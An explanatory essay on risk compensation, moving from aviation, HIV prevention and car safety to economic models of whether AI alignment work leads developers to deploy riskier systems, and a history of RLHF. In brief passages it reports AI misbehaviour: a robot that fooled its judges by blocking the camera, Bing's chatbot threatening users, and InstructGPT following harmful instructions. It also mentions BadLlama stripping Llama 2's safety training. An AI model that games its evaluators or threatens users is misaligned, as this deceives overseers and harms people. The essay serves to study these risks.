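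Since then, safety has improved faster than traffic has grown. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated the risk of death each time a passenger boards a plane. The table combines their figures with approximate passenger numbers.

| Period | Boardings per year | Risk of death per boarding | Implied deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 0.4 billion | 1 in 350,000 | 1,100 |
| 2018–22 | 3.2 billion | 1 in 13.7 million | 230 |

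Boardings grew eightfold, but the risk of death per boarding fell 39-fold, so deaths fell by about four fifths. The pandemic kept traffic unusually low in the second period, but even at the nearly 5 billion boardings of 2024, the same risk would mean around 350 deaths a year, less than a third of the annual deaths in the first period.

The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted 40.6 million flights in 2024 and 244 deaths on board in seven fatal accidents, or about 6 deaths per million flights. In the early 1970s there were perhaps 10 million flights a year, which would put the rate at roughly 110 deaths per million. More people died in 2025, when an Air India crash at Ahmedabad and a mid-air collision over Washington killed 305 people on the two airliners. Because one crash can change a year's total so much, averages over several years are more reliable.

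Airlines did use some of the added safety to save money. As engines became more reliable, regulators let two-engine planes fly ocean routes that had required three or four engines. But pilots have much less freedom than drivers to trade safety for speed. They follow detailed procedures, air traffic controllers watch them, and recorders preserve much of what they do. A crash can also kill them along with their passengers and drive away many of the airline's customers.

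Whether aviation safety reduced total deaths depends on what would have happened without it. If flying had stayed as dangerous as it was in 1929, it might have remained so rare that fewer people would die in planes today than actually do. But many travellers would have gone by car instead, and driving kills far more people per mile than flying does today. Improvements since the early 1970s have saved lives, unless the level of risk at that time would have prevented most of the later growth in air traffic.

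### HIV prevention drugs

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Some doctors feared that men who took it would stop using condoms. The PROUD trial in England tested this by randomly assigning 544 men who had sex with men to start PrEP either immediately or after a year. The men knew which group they were in, so those taking the drug could respond by taking more risks.

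Three men in the group given PrEP immediately caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that waited, an 86 per cent lower rate of infection. Other sexually transmitted infections were about equally common in both groups. However, more of the men on PrEP reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners.

Behaviour changed more as PrEP became common. Martin Holt and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men with casual partners in Melbourne and Sydney. Between 2013 and 2017, the share who took PrEP rose from 2 to 24 per cent, and the share who always used condoms fell from 46 to 31 per cent. HIV infections seem to have fallen even so. In New South Wales, Andrew Grulich and colleagues (2018) found that diagnoses among men who have sex with men fell from 295 in the year before a large PrEP programme to 221 in the year after it. More testing and treatment may also have contributed.

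If PrEP prevents 86 per cent of infections, exposure to HIV would have to grow about sevenfold to cancel the benefit. The drug does not prevent syphilis or gonorrhoea, so these infections may increase when men use fewer condoms.

*Give PrEP a chance* (2019) argues that researchers should stop discussing PrEP in terms of risk compensation, partly because later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. This goes too far, because most of the later work on cars suggests only that compensation is smaller than Peltzman thought, and the Australian surveys suggest that some men did take more risks in response to PrEP. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (2023) found that people also compensated for masks during the Covid-19 pandemic by keeping less distance from those who wore them, but that this offset at most part of the masks' protection.

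### What made success more likely

A safety measure is less likely to backfire when the harmful activity or exposure is already near its maximum. Most American families already had a car when seat belts became compulsory, so belts could not bring many new drivers onto the road. Before the measles vaccine, nearly every child caught measles, so even careless behaviour could not have caused many more cases. British mine owners, by contrast, still had plenty of gassy coal to open up. Airlines also had room to grow, and deaths fell after the 1970s only because the risk per passenger fell faster than passenger numbers rose.

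Whether a safety device reduces harm also depends on how much people gain by taking extra risks. A racing driver can win a race by taking more risks in a safer car, and a mine owner could sell the coal from a new seam. Someone who wears a seat belt has much less to gain from driving carelessly.

Users are also less likely to compensate for protection that works without their help or attention. A padded dashboard protects people who have never thought about it, whereas drivers feel better brakes at every hard stop. The safety lamp protected miners only while they kept it closed and undamaged. According to Vrolix, the traffic researcher Rune Elvik expects more compensation for equipment that prevents crashes than for equipment that only makes them less harmful. James Hedlund, another traffic researcher, says people will not compensate if they have no reason to change their behaviour or if others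 control it tightly. Tight control may help explain why airline pilots compensate so little.

Airbags fit this pattern less well. Vrolix reports that injury claims rose, relative to other cars, for 16 of 21 American models when airbags became standard. This is surprising because airbags work automatically and do nothing to prevent a crash, so drivers should have little reason to respond to them. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed individual drivers to account for cautious people being more likely to buy safer cars. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips. However, insurance claims are a poor measure of airbags' effect on deaths, because they include many minor injuries, some of which airbags can cause.

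People also have less reason to stop taking extra risks when others suffer the harm, as the danger to NASCAR's spectators and pit crews suggests. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, and drivers who speed because they feel safe still risk their own lives, but the owners who opened gassy mines rarely went down them.

None of these conditions is necessary or sufficient. They come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are better treated as hypotheses than as rules.

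### Why a list of failures gives no base rate

Hirschman's point that uneventful reforms go unnoticed also applies to safety devices, so we can't use the famous failures to estimate what share of all such devices backfire. In 1968 the US government issued 29 safety standards for cars, and few people could name more than a handful. Charles Kahane (2015), of the US road safety agency, estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 613,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. His method mainly measures how well each device protects people in a crash, so it could miss changes in how they drive. But even if riskier driving had cancelled half of the benefit, the equipment would still have saved about 300,000 lives.

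Researchers could estimate how often safety devices increase total harm by choosing a group of devices before they know the results, such as all 29 car standards, and measuring the effect of each. Car safety comes closest to having such a record. Winston and colleagues report that most tests of car safety policies have found some compensation, but only a minority of the studies reviewed by Vrolix and by Cohen and Einav found that total deaths rose. The true share may be even smaller, because surprising results are easier to publish. Backfire therefore seems uncommon for car safety equipment, but this is weak evidence of how often it happens with painkillers or mining lamps, whose users had different reasons to change their behaviour.

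## Models of when safety work raises risk

The record of cars, racing and aviation suggests that people offset more of a safety gain when the rewards for taking extra risk are large. Economists have used models to state this condition more exactly for AI. The models leave out most of what real companies do, so they cannot predict whether alignment work will backfire, but they identify the assumptions under which it would.

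### One developer

The economist Philip Trammell considers a single AI developer that knows the risks and would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else. Its system either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. C stands for how capable the system is or how widely the developer deploys it, with C = 0 as the most ambitious deployment that carries no risk of catastrophe. S stands for the safety work that other people have already done. The probability of survival is

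P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If C stays the same, more safety work always helps. With C at 1, for example, raising S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78.

But the developer chooses C after seeing S. It gets nothing in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is the value it puts on life without the system. It therefore maximises

P × (C + k)

Raising C by a small amount increases C + k in the proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces P in the proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, which gives

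C = S − k

P = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If S is no larger than k, the developer does not deploy and survival is certain. The table shows results for k = 1, first with no upper limit on C and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | Survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
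| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

Without a limit, safety work beyond S = 1 lowers the chance of survival towards 0.37. With a limit, the chance of survival falls until the developer reaches the limit, then rises because the developer can no longer respond to further safety work. But S has to pass 6 before the chance of survival is higher than it was at S = 2, and reach about 300 before that chance is back to 0.99.

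Trammell thinks some limit is realistic, since beyond a certain point more capability would not be worth its cost even if perfectly safe. Compensation should be strongest where fear of harm keeps people far below that point. Trammell's example is heroin. If it were only as dangerous as alcohol, many more people would probably use it, and it might well kill more people than it does now.

The developer in this model is acting rationally. Its expected payoff rises from 1.0 to 1.2, 1.9 and 4.1 as S rises from 1 to 2, 4 and 10. It accepts a lower chance of survival in return for a better life if it survives. Whether other people should object depends on whether they value survival and a better life the same way the developer does.

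### Safety work as a price cut

A developer in effect accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for more capability, and safety work makes that loss smaller for any given level of capability. If safety (S) doubles, the developer can have twice as much capability (C) at the same risk.

As with energy efficiency, the outcome depends on how much use grows in response. Risk rises if a one per cent increase in S leads the developer to raise C by more than one per cent. In Trammell's model without a limit, C rises by S/(S − k) per cent, which is more than one whenever k is positive. In the table, C triples when S doubles from 2 to 4.

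If k is zero, the developer considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe. C then rises in proportion to S, so survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. Safety work raises survival only if k is negative, which means the developer would rather risk catastrophe than live without AI. Most people would put k well above zero.

The result does not depend heavily on the exact formula for survival. Survival is already certain at C = 0, so safety work can improve it only at higher levels of C, which makes those levels more attractive. If survival is 1 − C²/S instead, with k still at 1, survival still falls from 0.89 to 0.78 as S rises from 1 to 8.

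The result depends more on other assumptions. Trammell assumes that the developer can raise C as far as it likes and does so immediately. In practice, a company may need months or years to build a more capable system, and until then the safety work reduces risk. Trammell also leaves out dangers that AI might help prevent, such as pandemics. For these and similar reasons, Trammell expects that compensation will usually be partial, but considers more than full compensation a serious possibility.

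### Misjudging the risk

Many people who work on AI safety think developers underestimate the risk. Suppose the developer always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With S at 2 and k at 1, survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61. This kind of error lowers survival at every level of safety work, and more safety work still reduces survival, as it did without the error.

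The direction of the effect can change if the developer misjudges how much additional safety work helps. Suppose the developer thinks that quadrupling S only doubles its protection, and acts as if the amount of safety work were √S. Survival then falls to 0.78 at S = 4 and rises after that, reaching 0.91 at S = 100, even with no limit on C. If the developer thinks that doubling S quadruples its protection, survival falls from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.02 at S = 4. Safety work is therefore least likely to backfire when the developer underestimates how much it helps.

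AI systems can easily look safer than they are. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, give the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It placed its gripper between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. They also worry that techniques that work on current models but would fail on more capable ones could persuade people that the later models will be safe too. For this reason, they suggest that Microsoft's failure to control its Bing chatbot in early 2023 may have been good for the world. The chatbot's strange behaviour did little damage and made many more people aware of the problem.

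### How rivalry uses up a safety gain

A developer with rivals has a further reason to use safety gains to increase capability. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets readers explore a model in which each company can build a better-performing system by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance. Each company can then push performance further and knows that its rivals can too, so the systems they release may be as risky as before.

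A simple contest, much cruder than theirs, shows how this could happen. Two companies choose performance levels C₁ and C₂, and each company's chance of winning the market is its share of the total. The probability of survival is e^(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), where S is the amount of safety work. The loser gets nothing, and in a catastrophe neither company gets anything. Each company's best choice is S/2, so total performance is always S and the probability of survival is always 0.37. Doubling the safety work doubles the performance of both systems, so each company's chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe stay the same. With three companies, the probability of survival is 0.14.

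The result changes if there is a point beyond which better performance costs too much to be practical. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, calls this point a performance boundary. If neither company in the contest could raise its performance above 4, survival would start to rise once S passed 8 and would reach 0.82 at S = 40.

This implies, oddly, that safety research does the most good when companies care little about safety, because they have no restraint left to relax. When companies are fairly careful, a small improvement may achieve nothing, and only a large one is sure to help.

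Rivalry can thus cancel a safety gain, but Modeling Cooperation considers the case where safety work raises risk "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In the app's model, this happens only if a breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Safety work backfires more easily in Trammell's model, partly because the developer may start out deploying nothing, so safety work that leads it to deploy creates a risk where there was none. A company in a race, however, is usually deploying something already.

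Cheaper computing power has a similarly mixed effect, since companies need it both to improve performance and to make systems safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, assume that

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

where safety is the odds that a company avoids a disaster and θ measures how much harder a better system is to make safe. With identical companies, a higher price for computing makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

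For example, if companies double both kinds of computing, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, those odds rise by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5 and fall by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to make computing cheaper or more expensive.

Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a company only somewhat more careful than its rivals often made a safe outcome less likely. A very large subsidy to one company made a safe outcome more likely, because its rivals could no longer compete and it could afford to spend heavily on safety.

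### Two race models from 2026

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses how fast to advance, while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises at a steady rate. There is no risk while both companies stay at or below that level, but if either goes above it, both may lose everything in a disaster.

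Suppose the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever a company is above the safe level. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety advances at speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible speed of development.

| Danger above the safe level | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint |
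| λ between the two cut-offs | Either racing or restraint |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cut-offs for λ are 0.5 and 1. At a λ of 1.2, the companies keep to the safe level and face no risk. Safety work backfires if it makes unsafe systems less dangerous and so reduces λ to 0.4. The companies then do better by racing, and their risk rises from zero to a substantial level.

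Other safety work has the opposite effect. If it raises g from 0.5 to 0.7, the safe level rises faster and companies gain less from racing. The cut-offs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, so restraint becomes possible again even with λ at 0.4. In this model, research that lets people safely use more capable systems is therefore better than research that only softens the consequences of going too fast. Much alignment work probably does some of both, though.

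Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies compensation among companies already racing. In the model, three AI labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on improving capabilities while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top experts in every field. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then makes safety research in the model more productive.

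| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs kept their old speed | Risk after labs speed up | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Labs offset about a quarter to a third of the benefit, similar to the rebound that economists find in households. The figures depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet, including how much a head start is worth. But the contrast with Trammell's model makes sense, because labs in this race already spend half their computing power on capabilities and so have less room to speed up than a developer that was holding back.

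### The dangerous valley

Even a single developer that understands the risk may release a system too early. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. A very badly aligned system is so likely to cause a catastrophe that even a selfish developer would not release it, and a very well aligned one is safe to release. A system between these extremes can be safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but too dangerous for society.

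The valley exists because much of the harm would fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread widely, appear late or are hard to trace. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer and 10 to everyone else. In a catastrophe, the developer would lose 100 and everyone else 900. The developer gains from a release if the risk is below 10 per cent, but society as a whole gains only if it is below 2 per cent.

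| Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release? | Result for society, including the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 8% | +2 | Yes | −60 |
| 1% | +9 | Yes | +10 |

Alignment work that cuts the system's risk from 15 to 8 per cent leaves society 60 units worse off, but further work that cuts the risk to 1 per cent makes the release worthwhile.

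The valley is wide in this example because the developer gets half the benefits but bears only a tenth of the harm. If it bore half the harm, its limit would also be 2 per cent and there would be no valley. If it bore more than half, it would withhold systems that society ought to have.

Trammell's model has a similar valley if other people value life without the system more than the developer does. Suppose they get the same benefits from C but put k at 5, while the developer puts it at 1. With no limit on C, their expected payoff falls from 5 to 3.6 as S rises from 1 to 3 and returns to 5 only when S reaches 8, while the developer's payoff rises throughout. At S = 8 the chance of survival is only 0.42, so the system can still be extremely dangerous after other people's payoff has recovered.

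Guest and colleagues point out that the problem can arise before release, because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous even in training. It can also arise when regulators approve a system without giving enough weight to the people it might harm. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall, provided that governments and funders deal with problems like this one.

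### Replies to Trammell

Some readers of Trammell's analysis objected that developers were not holding back, so safety work could not make them less cautious. The model supports this objection. A developer that ignores the risk entirely will set C at its limit of 3 whatever the value of S, so raising S from 2 to 10 raises the probability of survival from 0.22 to 0.74.

Trammell largely accepted this as a description of AI at the time, but expected it to change once companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits at a high risk. There are some signs of this change: Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. A company can support restraint in public without practising it, but if restraint does spread, compensation will become a more serious problem.

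The second reply is that much safety work reveals risk instead of reducing it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, for example, may show the developer that it is more dangerous than it seemed. In the earlier example of a developer that believed S was twice its true value, correcting the mistake would reduce C from 3 to 1 and raise survival from 0.22 to 0.61. Shared evidence also helps when several developers disagree about the risk, because the most optimistic one is likely to go ahead first.

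This is a good argument for testing, but it applies only when tests find danger. A test that finds little danger may lead a cautious developer to deploy more, which is the right response if the test is accurate but dangerous if it missed a risk.

Another reader doubted that developers and safety researchers want very different things, and thought they mainly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Trammell replied that this would not necessarily change the result. If a developer underestimates the risk by the same proportion at every level of safety, it still responds to more safety work by raising C.

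### Limits, prices and better-chosen research

If the danger comes from a rise in C, the direct remedy is to cap C. With S at 4 and k at 1, a cap of 1 raises the chance of survival in Trammell's model from 0.47 to 0.78. With the cap in place, more safety work raises it further, to 0.90 at S = 10. At S = 4, the cap lowers the developer's expected payoff from 1.9 to 1.6, so the developer would not choose it, but it raises the expected payoff from 3.8 to 4.7 for people who put k at 5.

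A fixed cap could also block systems that later turn out to be safe. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), Koh and Sanguanmoo instead propose a limit that changes over time. In their model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, and development cannot be undone. A regulator can limit how fast companies develop the technology and adjust that limit as evidence comes in, without knowing how each company learns or how much risk each wants to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

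Any limit on speed works much better if it applies to every company. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, the other two slow only a little and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A rule that holds all three to that pace lowers the risk to 6 per cent, although the transition then takes 69 months instead of 18. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, includes safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it could reduce risk but would not slow the race.

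Companies also need to see whether their rivals are keeping to a limit. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide a new model for longer, because it can build a lead before rivals respond.

Governments can instead try to change what a release is worth to the developer. In the dangerous valley example, the developer's limit would match society's if the developer bore 500 units of the harm instead of 100, or kept only 2 of its 10 units of gain. Making developers pay for harm has limits, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect. Guest and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above some very high level. They also suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release, and better security, to stop a reckless group from stealing and deploying a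 system that its developer had held back.

A weak safety standard can backfire if it applies only to the company that adapts an AI model, and not to the one that makes it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose that without rules the first company would raise safety to 0.5 and the second would raise it to 1.0. If a rule requires the second company to reach at least 0.8, the first may do nothing, knowing that the second has to reach 0.8 anyway, and the final product is less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies avoid this problem and can even leave both better off.

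Another option is to require more safety research while keeping capabilities on their original schedule, so that labs can't offset the safety gains by moving faster. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a single regulated lab that takes the extra computing power from its customers instead of from capability research. In the model, doing much of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. But a regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and some genuine safety research also advances capabilities.

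Researchers and funders can act without waiting for such rules. Trammell suggests favouring work that improves the safety of systems companies will deploy anyway over work that mainly makes it possible to deploy something more dangerous. Safety work also does more good if companies are slow to respond to it. But companies already have good reason to fix the systems they are about to sell, so outside researchers who work on those systems may only replace what the companies would have done themselves. Meanwhile, few people may be working on the more dangerous systems that come later.

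## Alignment as a condition for releasing AI models

Trammell's developer deploys more as other people make AI safer. AI companies now publish reasons for releasing some models and holding others back, so it is possible to check, at least roughly, whether they behave in this way. The argument that alignment will backfire has three premises:

1. Alignment techniques reduce the harm that an AI model does per use.
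2. Because of these techniques, companies deploy models more widely, or in riskier ways, than they otherwise would.
3. The harm from this extra deployment outweighs the harm that the techniques prevent.

If all three are true, total harm ends up higher than it would have been without alignment. The premise about deployment matches Buddle's testimony that owners had opened mines they could not have worked without the safety lamp. That premise could also be true of AI, because alignment can make a model useful enough for people to want it or harmless enough for a company to risk releasing it.

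### From raw language model to assistant

In a stage called pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code. The resulting base model continues whatever text a user types. In 2022 the AI company OpenAI published an example from its model GPT-3. When a user asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced similar requests, such as one to explain gravity to a six-year-old. These requests were a plausible continuation of the text, but they didn't give the user an explanation.

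Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model toward answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on it at OpenAI, first wrote about the idea in 2015. Two years later, he and his colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people judge, about 900 times, which of two video clips looked better. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he worked on RLHF to prepare for harder problems. More ambitious alignment methods also rely on expensive human judgements, and most researchers then thought it impractical to train models on them.

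For a language model, RLHF usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people rank them. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these rankings.
3. The language model answers new prompts, and the developer adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

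The scores in the second step have a precise meaning. The reward model estimates the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point means 73 per cent and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. In the third step, developers usually subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its version from the first step. Otherwise the model tends to produce odd answers that score well but people dislike.

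The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes a variant that Anthropic used for its Claude models, in which an AI model compares the answers instead of a person doing so.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied all three steps to GPT-3 with help from about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. The table compares the largest version with the original GPT-3.

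| Measure | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Which answer contractors preferred | InstructGPT's, 85% of the time |
| Made-up facts when working from a given text | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to questions that invite common errors | About twice as often |
| Toxic text when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text when asked to be toxic | Much more |
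| Stereotyped bias | No clear improvement |

InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's paying customers in January 2022. On 30 November the company released ChatGPT, a free public chatbot trained in a similar way. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of.

### More useful, and somewhat less harmful

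The largest gains in the table are in usefulness. The gains in harmlessness are smaller and depend on what the user wants, because InstructGPT also follows harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues thought this was perhaps the model's greatest limitation. When users wanted abusive text, InstructGPT did more harm per use than GPT-3, so the first premise has exceptions.

Researchers at Anthropic treated usefulness and harmlessness as separate goals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They collected separate judgements of which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. A reward model trained on only one kind of judgement did worse than chance at predicting the other. This makes sense, since the most helpful reply to a dangerous request is often the most harmful one. Training on both kinds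 produced an assistant that helped with most requests and refused many dangerous ones.

A developer can decide how much to train a model for helpfulness and how much for harmlessness, and the two affect deployment differently. Training for helpfulness raises demand, much as a more efficient engine did. Training for harmlessness makes a release less risky for the company. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, on a public website. It withdrew the model after three days because users kept getting confident nonsense from it. ChatGPT also made things up, but it was more willing to turn down requests and OpenAI had presented it more modestly, so it's hard to know how much RLHF contributed to the different outcomes.

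The Gradient argues that RLHF is "almost exactly tailored to build better products" and that it changes how a chatbot sounds rather than what the underlying model can do. This fairly describes training for helpfulness. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps sell it too, since few businesses want a chatbot that might embarrass them, but it also prevents some harm.

### Whether RLHF sped up AI

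Christiano wrote his post partly to answer people who thought RLHF had done more harm than good, by making AI profitable and so bringing dangerous systems closer. He accepted that it had some effect of this kind, and his "wild" guess was that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good conversations, would have been almost as good for business. He also expected that other people would have developed RLHF once it was worth money.

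Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought its launch did as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, was the only other leading company that had set up its own RLHF system by then. This is a good reason to doubt that somebody else would soon have done the same work.

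ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than RLHF. It ran on a newer base model, GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had designed it for conversation with the public, whereas GPT-3 was mainly for software developers. A more informative comparison is between two versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold in 2022. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly. It used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT. Christiano believed that tests comparing the two showed a real but modest improvement. Another commenter, who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT far better. OpenAI may also have trained the two versions on different data, so even this comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF.

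One commenter guessed that companies decide whether to launch a product largely by its bad answers, and that RLHF improves good answers only a little but is much better at preventing bad ones. Habryka saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. He thought Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and called the result "economically unviable".

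This is weak evidence because it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done a poor job, since the chatbot repeated itself more than other models without RLHF. Microsoft also kept the chatbot on the market, limiting each conversation to five questions but soon relaxing the limit.

Christiano and Habryka were closer than they had seemed. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano estimated that without the launch of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. That would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks,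 compared with the few days that Christiano attributed to his own work, though nobody can check any of these numbers.

Christiano also argued that faster investment later would offset part of such a delay. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested more suddenly when they realized their mistake. He expected most effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, so extra time before then would be less useful.

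Another commenter put the case against RLHF as a dilemma. If other people would have developed it anyway, the work of safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they were to blame for the faster progress. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it is bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but timing matters for the harms too. If RLHF helped safety research by arriving early, it also helped companies sell AI early.

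Habryka was probably right that the launch of ChatGPT mattered a lot, since investment in AI grew enormously afterwards. But much of its effect came from being a free, simple product that let people see how good language models had become. RLHF seems to have brought the boom forward somewhat rather than caused it.

### How safety research improves products

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, gives the example of a robot that can clean houses as well as a person can. Its makers would need a way to teach it what people want from a cleaner, which is hard to write as a formula. Without one, nobody would want the robot in their home. Garfinkel regards this as good news, because companies cannot make money from such robots until they have solved part of the alignment problem.

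However, that incentive lasts only until the robot is good enough to sell. A method that works for a cleaning robot may fail in a much more capable system, and profits from the robot can fund that system.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued more generally in 2024 that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until very capable AI arrives. Companies quickly use any method that makes a model do what people want, to launch products and to improve their own engineers' tools. Research on how models work inside can help developers make them more capable. A truthful model also gives truthful answers to someone who is building a dangerous one.

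Critch advises researchers to think about who will use their results and for what. He does not conclude that they should stop this work, and he thinks faster progress can even be safer if a delay would let unused computing power build up and lead to a sudden jump later.

"Almost always" seems too strong. One reader suggested that alarming demonstrations and tests for dangerous abilities are exceptions, because they make people more careful. The reader's example was BadLlama, a 2023 project in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

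Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, ask researchers to report how much a method improves both safety and general ability, as a way to tell which safety work speeds up AI. They say safety work has a "capabilities externality" when it also makes a model more capable in general. Training on user preferences is one of their examples, since users prefer smarter models. Truthfulness is another, because a model can give more true answers by knowing more as well as by being honest. In image recognition, more accurate models also tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar kinds of image, but researchers can improve this skill without improving accuracy.

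Their test would detect RLHF's effect on usefulness but miss safety work that affects only the decision to release a model. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks doesn't make the model more capable, but it may be the company's main reason for thinking the model is fit for public release.

Hendrycks and Mazeika mentioned the worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answered that many companies did not have a safety research team, but that people should guard against the problem in future. That was a reasonable answer in 2022, but by 2026 leading companies were giving their safeguards as a reason for release.

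### Release decisions in 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which was more capable than any model it had offered the public before. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as "made safe for general use" and warns that without safeguards, people could use its cybersecurity skills to do serious damage. When a user asks about certain topics, a less capable model answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and some of the redirected requests are harmless. The company chose such strict settings "to release the model both safely and quickly".

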